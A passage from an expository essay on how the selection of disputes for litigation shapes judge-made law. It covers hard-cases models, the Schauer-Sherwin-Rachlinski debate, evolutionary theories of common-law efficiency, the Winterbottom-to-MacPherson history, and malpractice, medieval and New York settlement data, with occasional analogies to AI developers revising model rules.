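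If importance is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.5, one case in six bends the rule, by an average of 0.125. Selecting close cases, as bargaining does in the Priest-Klein model, would tend to produce frequent small distortions. Selecting cases for public interest could do more harm, because an important case can move the rule a long way even if its facts are far from the line.

The model assumes that judges give the present case more weight than future ones. Judges who weighed every case equally would never bend the rule, because one outcome matters very little compared with all the others combined. The model also assumes that later judges cannot change the rule, and that the court has no other way to help the worker, such as equity, which allows relief outside the ordinary rules. An AI developer's position is different because a conversation is usually over by the time it becomes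 public, so a new rule cannot change how it went. For a developer, e would have to represent something like the value of showing that the same failure will not happen again.

A more basic problem is that the model assumes the missing fact should stay out of the rule. In *Winterbottom*, the driver's injury was a special hardship, and Baron Rolfe refused to let it change the rule. But the rule was bad, and New York's highest court rejected it in *MacPherson*. Shahshahani accepts that cases like the coach driver's may eventually have shown judges what was wrong with the old law. A hardship that the rule ignores may be irrelevant, or it may show that the rule is wrong, and a judge looking at one case may not be able to tell which.

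In an extension of the model that adds a second court, bad law can also come from a case with no special hardship. Appeal courts rarely disturb findings of fact, so a trial judge who wants a particular outcome can slant the findings to reach it. The appeal court sometimes responds by changing the rule to discourage such slanting. The risk of bad law is greatest in moderately close cases, and both courts can end up with a rule they like less than an available alternative.

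### When the same kind of party keeps appearing

One sympathetic worker may bend a rule once, but if the same kind of party keeps coming to court in a field of law, every rule in that field may bend in the same direction. Shahshahani's main example is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches. Under the exclusionary rule, prosecutors cannot use evidence that the police found through an illegal search. The people who ask courts to declare a search illegal are therefore mostly defendants trying to keep out evidence of their own guilt. Judges dislike letting a criminal go free, in Benjamin Cardozo's words, "because the constable has blundered".

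In several cases in the 1950s and 1960s involving suspects who had confided in undercover informants, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect what a suspect had freely told someone else. In the 1970s it applied the same principle to bank records and the phone numbers people dial. Hardly anyone can avoid sharing that information with a company, and most people who share it are not suspected of anything.

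Rules about who may sue can make this worse. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, human rights advocates and media organizations challenged a law that expanded government surveillance. They regularly communicated with foreigners whom the government could now monitor. The Court refused to hear their challenge because it thought the prospect of surveillance too speculative. Shahshahani expects judges to make surveillance law in cases about accused criminals and terrorists instead, and to protect privacy less as a result.

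In 2025 Shahshahani extended the argument to remedies. A strong remedy can weaken the right behind it, because a judge who wants to avoid applying it may rule that nobody violated the right. The exclusionary rule is an example. Shahshahani also suggests that hard cases have distorted trademark law, especially the rules on when a brand name becomes the ordinary word for a product, and explains some familiar habits of courts, such as deciding cases in unpublished opinions or on technicalities, as ways to keep hard cases from shaping the law.

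The Fourth Amendment example is the closest match in this literature to a biased stream of cases distorting a rule. But nobody can observe what the law would be if innocent people had brought most of the cases, and judges may have other reasons to side with the police, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

### Lawyers who choose their cases

Some lawyers take cases mainly to change the law, as the NAACP did in its campaign against segregated schools. Shahshahani adds a lawyer of this kind to the model. The lawyer has her own preferred cutoff and does not care who wins. She sees one randomly drawn case and decides whether to bring it. If she declines, the court makes its rule from another random case.

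In the model, a lawyer improves the law on average, however extreme her aims are. Suppose she wants a cutoff of 1, as far as possible from the best rule of 1/2. She will bring a case that would raise the cutoff or leave it unchanged, but she will decline one that would lower it. The random case that replaces it can still move the cutoff in either direction, but five times out of six it leaves the cutoff unchanged. The expected distortion therefore falls from about 0.021 to about 0.012.

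The benefit can disappear if the lawyer has many cases to choose from. Shahshahani examines this in a simpler version in which each case sets the cutoff at its own position on the line. With random cases, the cutoff lands an average of 0.25 from the best rule. A lawyer who can wait long enough will find a case almost exactly where she wants the cutoff. If she wants it at 0.7, it ends up about 0.2 from the best rule, which is closer than the average for random cases. If she wants it at 0.8, it ends up about 0.3 away, which is farther than that average.

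A possible example of modest influence is *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.* (1970), which made a tenant's duty to pay rent depend on the landlord keeping the home fit to live in. The legal services office that began the litigation chose a sympathetic tenant to lead it, and the lawyers took bags of dead mice and roaches to the courtroom. They never controlled which cases reached the courts, because ordinary landlords and tenants kept suing each other. Shahshahani thinks the lawyers helped modernize an outdated area of law, though critics of *Javins* argue that such protections raise rents and reduce the supply of housing.

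The result depends on the lawyer's interest in the rule, which leads her to turn down many cases that would bend it the wrong way, even if they would make good stories. Someone who chose cases for their stories would have no reason to turn these down.

### Schauer's claim about ordinary cases

Holmes regarded great cases and hard cases as exceptions. Schauer argues that an ordinary case can also mislead a court, just because it is the one the judge has to decide. Anyone who writes a rule has to imagine the events it will govern. A judge does this with only one example in front of her, and she may assume that the others are similar.

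Schauer bases this on three findings from psychology. The first is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who have just lived through a hurricane overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. People think a make of car is less reliable after a friend describes one breaking down. Similarly, a judge who has spent weeks on a dispute about a dishonest expert may overestimate how many experts are dishonest.

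Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. Car dealers exploit it when they name a high first price. The effect persists even when experimenters warn people about it, so Schauer thinks a judge who recognizes a case as unusual may still adjust too little. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply published alongside Schauer's article in 2006, Sherwin notes that anchoring mainly affects numerical estimates. It may matter when a court sets damages or a time limit, but most legal rules contain no numbers.

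Issue framing occurs when emphasis on some features of a problem leads people to neglect the rest. A judge who tries conscientiously to think of other cases might still pick mostly those that share the striking features of the present one.

The duty to decide adds to these effects. Schauer takes this idea from Jerome Frank and Karl Llewellyn, American legal scholars of the early twentieth century who thought judges feel a strong pull toward the fair result on the facts. Deciding a case is also demanding, and people absorbed in a demanding task can overlook things in plain view, as pilots busy with their controls sometimes fail to see another airplane. A court could avoid the problem by deciding the present case wrongly for the sake of a better rule, or by limiting its decision to the facts of that case. Schauer thinks courts more often announce whatever rule leads most directly to the result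 they want.

The judge in Shahshahani's model knows which rule is best but departs from it somewhat for the sake of one party, whereas Schauer's judge may sincerely believe she is writing the best rule. Better information about other cases could help Schauer's judge, but it would not help Shahshahani's, who already knows what harm the bent rule will do.

Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, another reply from 2006, describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon that suggests how the two problems can merge. Participants had to decide whether someone was liable for posting allegedly defamatory material on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether such a board was like a newspaper. Some participants read good things about the defendant's character and others read bad things. This information affected both whether they found the defendant liable and whether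 they thought a bulletin board was like a newspaper. They seem to have adjusted their view of the general question to suit the result they wanted. Experiments with judges provide a more direct test.

Schauer agrees with defenders of the common law that a real case teaches the judge something, but argues that the experiments already allow for this. A recent hurricane gave people some information about hurricanes, and they still made worse predictions because of it. This argument is weak because the experiments compare people's estimates with a correct answer, whereas the question for lawmaking is whether a judge would write a better rule with no real case at all. Some psychologists also think that mental shortcuts such as availability usually serve experienced people well.

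### *Sullivan* and *Kumho Tire*

Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had won a large libel judgment against the newspaper over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement that contained minor errors. Southern officials were using such suits to punish the movement and the northern press. The Supreme Court had almost no experience with libel, which it had treated as outside the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It ruled that public officials can win a libel case only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

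The new rule governed every later libel suit by a public official, including suits unrelated to civil rights. Schauer doubts that the same justices would have chosen it if someone had simply asked them to write a libel rule, and points out that no other country adopted it in the next forty years. The Court also applied its new test to the facts itself, which it rarely does, so that Alabama's courts could not reach the same result again. That supports the view that the justices cared a great deal about the outcome of this case.

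The comparison with other countries is less persuasive, since they do not have the First Amendment and might have rejected the rule whatever the facts. Schauer uses "distortion" to mean any departure from the rule that the justices would otherwise have written, so he can call *Sullivan* a possible case of lucky distortion without claiming that the actual malice rule was wrong. *Sullivan* is decent evidence that the facts of a case can move a rule. Showing distortion in the sense of a gap from the best rule would also require evidence that the facts moved it in the wrong direction, which *Sullivan* does not provide.

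In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), a tire failed after its owner had driven it until it was bald and had it badly repaired several times. An expert for the plaintiffs was prepared to blame a defect in the tire's design or manufacture. Trial judges already screened scientific experts, and the Supreme Court extended that screening to other kinds of experts. Schauer argues that the Court designed its rule to keep out bogus experts without any serious data on how common they are.

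The lack of data is a fair criticism, but the case did not cause it. A committee writing the same rule without a case before it might have had no better data. To show that the facts of the case influenced the rule, we would need some reason to think the Court would have been more lenient if its first such case had involved a good expert. The result in *Kumho Tire* is consistent with Schauer's theory, but also with a general dislike of weak expert testimony on the Court's part.

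Schauer admits that his examples may be unrepresentative, and that a writer looking for distorted rules is subject to the same biases as a judge. He offers the examples only as proof that the effect exists. He took most of them from the Supreme Court because it hears so few of the cases brought to it, only 83 of 7,781 in its 2003 term. In his view, a court with that much choice should be unusually good at resisting odd facts, so distortion there implies more of it elsewhere. This does not follow if the Court chooses cases partly for their public importance, because in Shahshahani's model such cases are the most likely to bend a rule.

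Thomas (2013), in *How Atypical, Hard Cases Make Bad Law*, finds a similar pattern in three later Supreme Court decisions: *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* and *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Thomas argues that in each, extraordinary facts led the Court to change the law for ordinary cases. *Wal-Mart* was a suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women, but the stricter test for group lawsuits that it produced also applies to much smaller groups. Thomas does not consider every controversial case atypical, and excludes *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision on political spending by corporations. A critic again picked the examples, so they cannot show how often unusual facts change the law.

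### What precedents and real cases can add

Sherwin agrees that a single case can mislead a judge, but thinks Schauer underrates the value of the earlier decisions that judges look up before they write an opinion. A judge who wants to change a sound rule because it gives a bad result will normally find at least one earlier case in which it gave a good one. Sherwin thinks one or a few such examples may be enough to stop the current case from misleading the judge, especially in an appeal court, which does not hear the witnesses. If no rule applies, the judge will at least have read about a wider range of facts before making one.

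Searching for analogies has a similar effect. In a Kentucky case from 1929, the owner of a cave's entrance and the owner of the land above part of the cave both claimed the space underground. If earlier courts had given minerals to whoever owned the surface, a judge might reason that caves are like minerals and should go to the same person. Sherwin thinks the likeness matters only if a general rule giving everything underground to the surface owner makes sense. But in looking for likenesses, the judge has to compare many sets of facts. She can then adjust the proposed rule and her views of the cases until they fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Judges who argue by analogy also tend to make narrow rules, which limits the damage if a rule is wrong.

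Sherwin has no data on how well any of this works, and concedes that precedent and analogy both carry old mistakes forward. Reading earlier decisions corrects for the oddity of a single case but not for a bias that runs through all of them, because they come from the same stream of cases as the present one. A judge who read fifty Fourth Amendment decisions would mostly be reading about people accused of crimes. In *Sullivan*, the justices had almost no First Amendment decisions on libel to consult.

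Rachlinski accepts most of Schauer's criticisms and adds some. Judges who see one dispute at a time can lose their sense of proportion. In a study by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, people who each judged only one case awarded more punitive damages for an outrageous fraud than for a reckless physical injury, but people who judged both awarded more for the injury. Trials also focus on blame for past harm. A hearing on whether airlines should install a safety device would cover the device's costs and benefits. A trial over a crash might cover them too, but it would also include a family's testimony about the person they lost.

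Even so, Rachlinski does not conclude that legislatures make better rules. How a problem is presented changes how people think about it, and a concrete setting sometimes helps. In one well-known puzzle, four cards show E, F, 3 and 8, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. Fewer than a quarter choose correctly, which means turning over E and 8. About three-quarters succeed at a logically identical task, checking for underage drinking among a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Spotting violations of a known rule is easier than writing a good rule, but the puzzle does show that people can reason less well when a problem is abstract.

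Legislatures run into those problems when they fail to foresee how people will use a law. Congress passed the RICO statute to fight the mafia, and lawyers have since used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Rachlinski also argues that deciding case by case makes it easier to arrive at simple, elegant rules. Simplicity helps people who have to follow the law, though the rule in *Winterbottom* was simple too. On this view, each method hides part of the problem, and the better choice depends on the subject.

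Schauer concedes much of this. Legislatures also react to vivid events, and sometimes name the resulting laws after the victims. Megan's Law, on notifying communities about sex offenders, followed the murder of seven-year-old Megan Kanka. Lobbyists supply legislators with memorable stories, and a legislator with no real case in mind may be misled by an imaginary one. An AI developer that rewrites its instructions after a news report is in much the same position as these legislators, because it has a vivid example but no duty to decide a dispute. Schauer suspects that real cases distort rules more than imagined ones do, and that having to decide them makes the distortion worse. He calls the comparison between real and imagined cases a testable hypothesis, but says in a footnote that he will not test it himself.

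## Theories of whether later cases repair a bad rule

A court that adopts a bad rule may get a chance to correct it, because the rule will keep causing disputes and some of them will reach a judge. Many lawyers have believed that the common law improves, or "works itself pure", in this way. They credit the phrase, which comes from a 1744 case, to Lord Mansfield. In the 1970s economists turned this belief into a theory with specific assumptions.

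In these theories, a rule is efficient if it keeps the total cost of accidents, precautions and lawsuits as low as possible. This is a narrow test of a good rule because it ignores who bears the cost, but it makes the argument easy to follow in numbers.

### Why bad rules might attract more lawsuits

Richard Posner had suggested that judges make efficient rules on purpose. Paul Rubin and George Priest, in separate articles in 1977, argued that the law could improve even if judges paid no attention to efficiency.

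Rubin argues that people litigate a bad rule until a court replaces it and then settle, because the side the bad rule hurts has more at stake than the side it helps. Suppose that inspecting wheels would cost a carmaker $10,000 a year and prevent injuries that cost an insurer $50,000 a year. The carmaker skips the inspections if the law does not make it pay for injuries. The insurer would gain $50,000 a year from a change in the law, and the carmaker would lose only $10,000, so the carmaker cannot offer enough to make the insurer give up its challenge, and they go to court. Once a court makes the carmaker liable, the carmaker would gain only $10,000 a year by restoring the old rule, while the insurer would lose $50,000. The insurer will therefore accept a low settlement rather than put the new rule at risk.

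This works only if both sides expect more disputes of the same kind. Miceli (2008) points out in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* that, in Rubin's model, people with a single dispute would always settle, so the law would never change. Donald MacPherson presumably did not expect another dispute over a collapsed wheel, so he had little to gain from a better rule for later drivers.

In Priest's version, a bad rule leads to more trials even without repeated disputes. It causes greater losses, which raise the sums at stake, and people are more likely to go to trial over larger sums. In the traffic example, doubling the $100,000 claim would lower the disagreement needed for a trial from 20 percentage points to 10.

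### Progress by coin toss

Miceli derived a formula for where this process ends. For example, 100 states might all start with the bad rule. Each year, the rule goes to court in 30 percent of the states with the bad rule and 10 percent of the states with the good one. The judges are equally likely to keep the rule or switch to the other, so each year 15 percent of the bad rules become good and 5 percent of the good rules become bad.

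| Year | States with the good rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 20 | 74 |
| Long run | 75 |

The judges know nothing about the merits of either rule, but three-quarters of the states end up with the good one because the bad one faces more coin tosses. Progress then stops. With 75 good rules and 25 bad ones, the judges replace about four of each every year. In general, if people litigate the bad rule at a rate b and the good rule at a rate g, the long-run share of good rules is:

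b / (b + g)

Respect for precedent slows this process. If judges switch rules in only one case in ten, the good rule takes 27 years instead of five to reach 50 states. Its long-run share of states is still 75 percent, as long as litigation rates stay the same.

Biased judges can change how many states end up with the good rule. Suppose each judge switches only to the rule he or she prefers. If three-quarters of the judges prefer the bad rule, the good one ends up in half the states, and if nine-tenths do, in a quarter of them. *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, by Depoorter and Rubin, reports a more general result from another of Miceli's papers, that bias can outweigh the effect of case selection when the share of judges opposed to the better rule is larger than the chance that a litigated case involves the worse one. In this example that chance is 75 percent.

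The argument depends on people litigating bad rules more often than good ones, and Miceli's own model of accidents shows why they might not. Suppose that carmakers cause 10 accidents a year in each state that makes them liable, and that four go to trial. Under the bad rule, which doesn't make them liable, they take less care and cause 20 accidents, but only two go to trial because the victims have little hope of winning. The good rule is then litigated twice as often as the bad one, and under the formula, only a third of the states would have the good rule.

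Miceli still finds some tendency toward efficiency, because trials are expensive and a rule that causes many of them is less likely to be efficient. That is true, but if the ten extra accidents in this example do more harm than the combined cost of two extra trials and the precautions, liability is the better rule, and most states would still end up without it.

### What the objections change

In Miceli's model, judges either keep a rule or replace it. Depoorter and Rubin describe an objection that real precedents also grow stronger or weaker, so a failed challenge can leave a bad rule more secure. Suppose a rule has a one-in-five chance of being overturned at its first challenge, and each decision upholding it halves the chance at the next. The probability that a court will ever overturn it is then only about 35 percent, no matter how many people challenge it.

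Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that courts see a biased sample of cases, partly because of the rules already in force. For example, a rule might require an inspection method that only large factories can afford. Some small workshops close, and the cars they would have built never lead to lawsuits. The cases that reach court involve large factories that skipped an inspection that was cheap for them, so the rule looks sensible. The workshops' losses make the rule inefficient but don't lead to litigation, which removes the link between inefficiency and litigation that Rubin and Priest relied on. A judge who tries to learn from the cases may also become more confident in the rule.

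Even when a bad rule hurts people who could sue, each may have too little at stake to challenge it. If the $50,000 in yearly injury costs falls on 1,000 drivers instead of one insurer, each loses an average of $50 and has little reason to pay for an appeal, while the carmaker still has $10,000 a year to protect. Companies that repeatedly face the same kind of suit also learn how to litigate it and can spread the cost over many cases. Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, accepted that parties with a stake in a rule may prevail whether or not the result is efficient.

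Plaintiffs sometimes have the advantage over companies. Depoorter and Rubin describe lawyers for accident victims as an organized group with a lasting interest in larger awards, whereas many defendants care only about the present case. They also describe a model by Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi in which plaintiffs take borderline claims only to sympathetic judges. Those judges then set more of the precedents, which gradually influence every judge.

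Pressure from litigants can therefore push the law either way. Zywicki notes that scholars have used it to explain both the common law's historical tendency toward efficient rules and its more recent movement away from them. Because this explanation fits both trends, it cannot predict whether a particular rule will improve. *Judge Made Law*, an encyclopedia entry on these theories, concludes that the evolutionary models have been useful for other purposes but have not explained why the common law would be efficient.

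### Biased judges who add a fact

Judges can also change the law by distinguishing a precedent. They accept the earlier decision but hold that it does not settle the new case, because of a relevant fact that the earlier court did not consider. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) models this process with judges who favor one side.

In their example, an unleashed dog bites someone and a court must decide whether the owner was negligent. The decision depends on how aggressive the dog is (a) and how crowded the place is (d), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideally, the owner should pay when a + d is at least 1. Even a gentle dog should be on a leash at a playground, but a fairly fierce one can run free in an empty forest.

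The first case concerns only aggressiveness, so the judge sets a cutoff for that alone. An unbiased judge who thinks the two kinds of mistake equally bad sets it at 0.5. If every combination of dog and place is equally common, this rule gives the wrong result 25 percent of the time. A later judge has to keep the cutoff but can add location. If that judge is also unbiased, owners of dogs below the cutoff pay only in the most crowded quarter of places, owners of dogs above it pay everywhere except the emptiest quarter, and the error rate falls to 12.5 percent.

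Suppose the first judge favors bite victims and sets the cutoff at 0.25. The rule is wrong 31 percent of the time, and nine-tenths of the mistakes favor victims. A later judge, equally biased toward owners, adds location to the rule in a way that favors them. The error rate falls to 20 percent, although nine-tenths of the mistakes now favor owners.

Gennaioli and Shleifer show that this improvement holds on average, however polarized the judges are, as long as they find it easy enough to distinguish precedents. Some disagreement helps, because a judge who is content with the old rule may not bother to refine it. But the law can still get worse over some sequences of rulings, and it reaches the best possible rule only if every judge is unbiased, changing the law takes little effort, and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful to society.

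The average improvement comes from the added fact, and judges in the model can add only facts that affect the danger. Real judges may be swayed by irrelevant facts, such as the death threats in *Garcia v. Google*. Adding a fact because it is striking can make a rule more complicated without making it more accurate, so the model does not resolve the concern that a vivid case misleads the judge about which facts matter.

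### Too many corrections, or too few

Schauer thinks later cases can lead courts both to change good rules and to leave bad ones alone. His argument about good rules starts from the fact that every general rule sometimes gives the wrong result. For example, an American securities law restricts quick resales by anyone who owns more than 10 percent of a company's stock, to stop insider trading. It applies to an innocent owner of 10.01 percent but not to an owner of 9.99 percent who trades on inside information.

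A rule that gives the right result 99 percent of the time may be very good, but a court that sees only the other 1 percent will think it needs changing. Suppose a rule governs 10,000 events and is wrong in 100 of them, and people litigate only those 100. If the court adopts a new rule that corrects all 100 but gives the wrong result in 3 percent of the other 9,900, the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 297. Schauer adds that hindsight makes this error more likely, because judges who know about a bad result tend to think that a better rule would have anticipated it.

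He argues that bad rules can persist because people settle. If a precedent is clear, both sides can predict who will win, even when the precedent is wrong. They therefore settle before trial, or after judgment but before an appeal, and the dispute never reaches a court that could have corrected the rule. Meanwhile, courts may have built other doctrines on the mistake, and these can survive after the original rule is gone. When a court does correct the rule, it is again deciding a single case with its own odd facts, so the correction may introduce a new mistake.

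These arguments are in some tension, because the securities rule is clear about the owner of 10.01 percent, so by Schauer's reasoning that owner should settle rather than give a court the chance to make an exception. Both can hold, but probably for different rules. If courts make exceptions readily, people whom a clear rule treats badly have a reason to sue, and the danger is too much change. If courts follow precedent strictly, those people give up, and good and bad rules both last longer. Schauer also allows that companies and others who expect many similar disputes may challenge a clear rule, and that courts can use disputes where a rule is unclear to move it away from a mistake.

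### From *Winterbottom* to *Donoghue*

The law on defective products changed through such disputes. In 1842, *Winterbottom v. Wright* limited suits over these products to people who had a contract with the supplier. If courts had applied this limit without exception, an injured customer who had dealt only with a shop would have had little reason to sue the manufacturer, and judges might have had few chances to reconsider the rule.

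*Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) created an exception that kept the question before the courts. A woman became ill after taking belladonna, a poison, from a jar its maker had mislabeled as dandelion extract. She had no contract with the maker, but New York's highest court held it liable because a mislabeled poison put lives in imminent danger. Lawyers then argued about which other products were dangerous enough. The court refused to extend the exception to a steam boiler in *Losee v. Clute* (1873), but extended it to a scaffold in *Devlin v. Smith* (1882) and a coffee urn in *Statler v. Ray* (1909).

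Because earlier decisions had gone both ways, injured people and manufacturers could each hope to win in court. Buick appealed instead of paying MacPherson, which gave the court a chance to revisit the rule in 1916. Judge Benjamin Cardozo used the earlier exceptions to argue that even a product of an ordinarily safe kind could be dangerous if it was made carelessly, as a car with a weak wheel was. This widened the exception so much that little of the old limit remained.

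Courts took 74 years after *Winterbottom* to repair the rule in New York and 90 years in Britain, where the House of Lords decided *Donoghue v Stevenson* by three votes to two in 1932. Lord Atkin, in the majority, relied partly on *MacPherson*, although American decisions could not bind British courts.

The long delay fits Schauer's prediction that correction will lag behind error, but it may exaggerate the lag, because the old limit probably became more harmful as factories sold more goods through dealers rather than directly to buyers. Priest's theory also fits, since cars caused more injuries and so more disputes, but the growth in injuries could have changed judges' minds without changing which cases they saw. Lawyers remember this history because the repair succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many bad rules survived because their boundaries were too clear to dispute.

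### Conditions for self-correction

We can check whether a rule-maker corrects its mistakes only if there is some agreement on what counts as a mistake. *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law* (2025) finds no general movement toward efficient rules in the law of accidents, bankruptcy, patents or corporations. It treats antitrust law, which governs competition between companies, as the exception, partly because antitrust has a single goal. Where a rule has several goals, the checks below need to count each kind of mistake separately.

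| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The people whom a rule harms can bring its failures to the rule-maker. | Take a random sample of the events the rule governs, and compare the mistakes in it with those in the cases that arrive. |
| Bad rules attract more challenges than good ones. | Have outsiders grade a set of rules, then compare how often people challenge the good and the bad ones. |
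| A challenge has a real chance of success, even after earlier ones have failed. | Count the challenges that led to a change, and see whether the share falls each time the rule-maker upholds the rule. |
| The rule-maker's bias is not strong enough to cancel the effect of the challenges. | Compare the share of decision-makers who prefer the worse rule with the share of challenges that would concern it if both rules were equally common. |
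| The rule-maker sees where the rule works as well as where it fails. | Look for evidence about ordinary cases in the reasons for each change. |
| The correction removes more mistakes than it adds. | Apply the old and new rules to the same random sample and count the mistakes under each. |

A court can rarely run checks that need a random sample of disputes, because it has no record of the disputes that nobody brought. An AI developer that keeps records of its models' conversations could run such checks. For example, it could grade a random sample of conversations for over-refusals and dangerous answers, then compare the proportion of each with its proportion in the complaints that led the developer to change a rule.

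## Court records on selection and legal change

A few researchers have found records that let them compare disputes that courts decided with those that ended some other way. Such records are rare because settled cases usually have no ruling and the parties often keep the terms private.

### Malpractice claims with and without errors

Insurers keep a file on every malpractice claim against the doctors they cover, whether or not it goes to trial. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, drew a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. A physician read each file and scored, from 1 to 6, how likely it was that a medical error had harmed the patient. The researchers counted a score of 4 or more as an error. By that standard, errors caused 63 percent of the injuries.

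Claims without an error went to trial 23 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for claims with an error. As a result, claims without an error made up more than half of those that reached trial, though they were only a little over a third of all claims. Patients won 21 percent of the verdicts and received some payment in 61 percent of the claims that ended out of court.

Doctors and their insurers apparently settled many of the claims they deserved to lose and were more likely to fight the others. They may have known more than the patients, as in the example of the 30 surgeons, or had more at stake, because a public verdict could damage a doctor's reputation. The data can't separate these explanations.

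Selection also seems to have moved the win rate away from 50 percent. Patients won 43 percent of the trials that involved an error and 9 percent of those that did not. If every claim had gone to trial, and the settled claims in each group had won as often as the tried ones, patients would have won about 30 percent of trials.

The study's main weakness is that the physicians could see how each claim had ended. The researchers told them to ignore this, but a reviewer who knows that a jury cleared the doctor may be less inclined to find an error. Since juries cleared most doctors, this would exaggerate the gap between 23 and 10 percent. Judging errors was also difficult. A second physician reviewed a tenth of the files without seeing the first review, and the two reviewers' agreement on whether there had been an error scored 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For missed or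 delayed diagnoses, it was only 0.42. However, the differences between the two kinds of claim barely changed when the researchers left out the close calls.

Studdert and Mello (2007) used the same claims in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* to study payments that did not match the medical facts. A trial verdict was the strongest predictor that a patient with a good claim would receive nothing. Studdert and Mello suggest that injured patients do badly in front of juries. But selection could produce the same pattern if the errors doctors chose to defend in court were the hardest to prove.

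*Settlement Out of Court* (Danzon and Lillard, 1983) found similar differences in claims that insurers closed in 1974 and 1976. Patients won 28 percent of verdicts but received a payment in 51 percent of the claims that ended out of court. The average award at trial was $102,000, compared with $26,000 in a settlement. Danzon and Lillard attributed these gaps largely to the way cases were selected for trial.

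Even a complete set of insurers' files leaves out most medical negligence. Earlier research cited by Studdert and colleagues found that the great majority of patients injured by negligence never sue. A court that relied only on its own cases would learn nothing about those patients.

### Medieval verdicts in settled cases

Courts almost never say who would have won a case that settled, but for a few decades English judges routinely did. In the thirteenth century, victims of crime or their relatives often brought their own prosecutions, and they could settle with the accused. After 1239, judges usually sent the accused to a jury even if the case had settled. The jurors were local men who were supposed to know the facts already, so they could reach a verdict without the prosecutor's help.

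In a 1247 case, John son of Benedict accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him. They had struck him on the head with a hatchet, taken him by boat to another county and framed him for theft. John settled and told the judges he did not want to prosecute. The jurors reported the settlement and the crime, and Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, or about $40,000 in 2011 money.

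In *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, Klerman (2012) compared 240 cases from 1239 to 1263 whose records include both the verdict and how the prosecution had ended.

| How the prosecution ended | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor dropped it | 57 | 74 percent | 5 percent | 21 percent |
| The two sides settled | 60 | 10 percent | 8 percent | 82 percent |
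| The prosecutor continued to trial | 123 | 33 percent | 30 percent | 37 percent |

Defendants were guilty in a much larger share of settled cases than of litigated ones. (Klerman and Lee accidentally swap the 82 and 37 percent figures in their 2025 review.) Defendants probably had more at stake than prosecutors, because a convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the king and the prosecutor received none of it. They may also have known more about the crime. As with the malpractice claims, either difference would lead defendants to settle the cases they expected to lose.

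Looking only at trials can be misleading, as the theft cases show. Juries found defendants guilty in 56 percent of the theft cases that prosecutors took to trial and 75 percent of those that settled. The cases that went to trial were therefore more favorable to defendants, even though the 56 percent figure alone seems to contradict the prediction that defendants with more to lose will win most trials.

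More than half of the settled cases in the full set of records have no verdict. If all of those defendants were innocent, only about 38 percent of settled cases involved someone guilty as charged, and the difference disappears. Klerman thinks this is unlikely, because clerks reliably recorded innocent verdicts when prosecutors dropped a case. Jurors may also have assumed that anyone who settled was guilty, but Klerman replies that this assumption would make sense only if guilty defendants were more likely to settle.

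Modern malpractice suits and medieval prosecutions have little in common, and the two studies of them have different weaknesses. Since both studies support the same conclusion, selection explains their results better than a peculiarity of either set of records does.

### Why equal averages do not rule out selection

Data from New York seem at first to show the opposite. Since 1957, lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx who work for a share of the client's recovery have had to file a confidential statement when a case ends. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) uses 292,689 of these statements from 2004 to 2013. The two sides settled 84 percent of the claims, clients abandoned 13 percent, and courts decided only 1.3 percent.

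The average settlement was $89,168, and the average recovery in claims that courts decided was $92,534, counting a loss as zero. If defendants usually knew more than plaintiffs and settled the claims they expected to lose, settlements should have averaged more than judgments.

Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, compared the averages and the full distributions of settlements and court awards. Because a settlement already reflects the risk that the plaintiff would have lost, they multiplied court awards by plaintiffs' overall chance of winning, which was 29 percent. The distributions of settlements and adjusted awards were remarkably similar. This could mean that selection has little or no effect, and they built a model in which this is true. But they also showed that models with selection could fit the same data.

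One reason is that opposite biases can cancel out. Defendants may know more than plaintiffs in some kinds of case and less in others, so courts may see unusually weak claims in the first group and unusually strong claims in the second.

Another problem is that the amount of money depends on both the strength of a claim and the size of the loss. A plaintiff with a 90 percent chance of winning $100,000 can expect $90,000 on average, and so can a plaintiff with a 30 percent chance of winning $300,000. If all the strong claims settled and all the weak ones went to trial, the average expected amounts in the two groups would match even though the judge saw only weak claims. A judge deciding when defendants should be liable needs to know how strong the claims are. The malpractice and medieval studies measured that more directly, so they are better evidence on the selection that matters for a liability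 rule.

The comparison also leaves out the claims that clients abandoned, which outnumbered those that courts decided ten to one. Many of these abandoned claims were probably weak, like the dropped prosecutions in medieval England. The New York cases that reached a judgment could therefore differ from claims as a whole, even if they closely resembled the cases that settled.

Other courts do show selection by value. Klerman and Lee report that Leandra Lederman found American tax cases were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake.

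### Tests of the fifty-percent prediction

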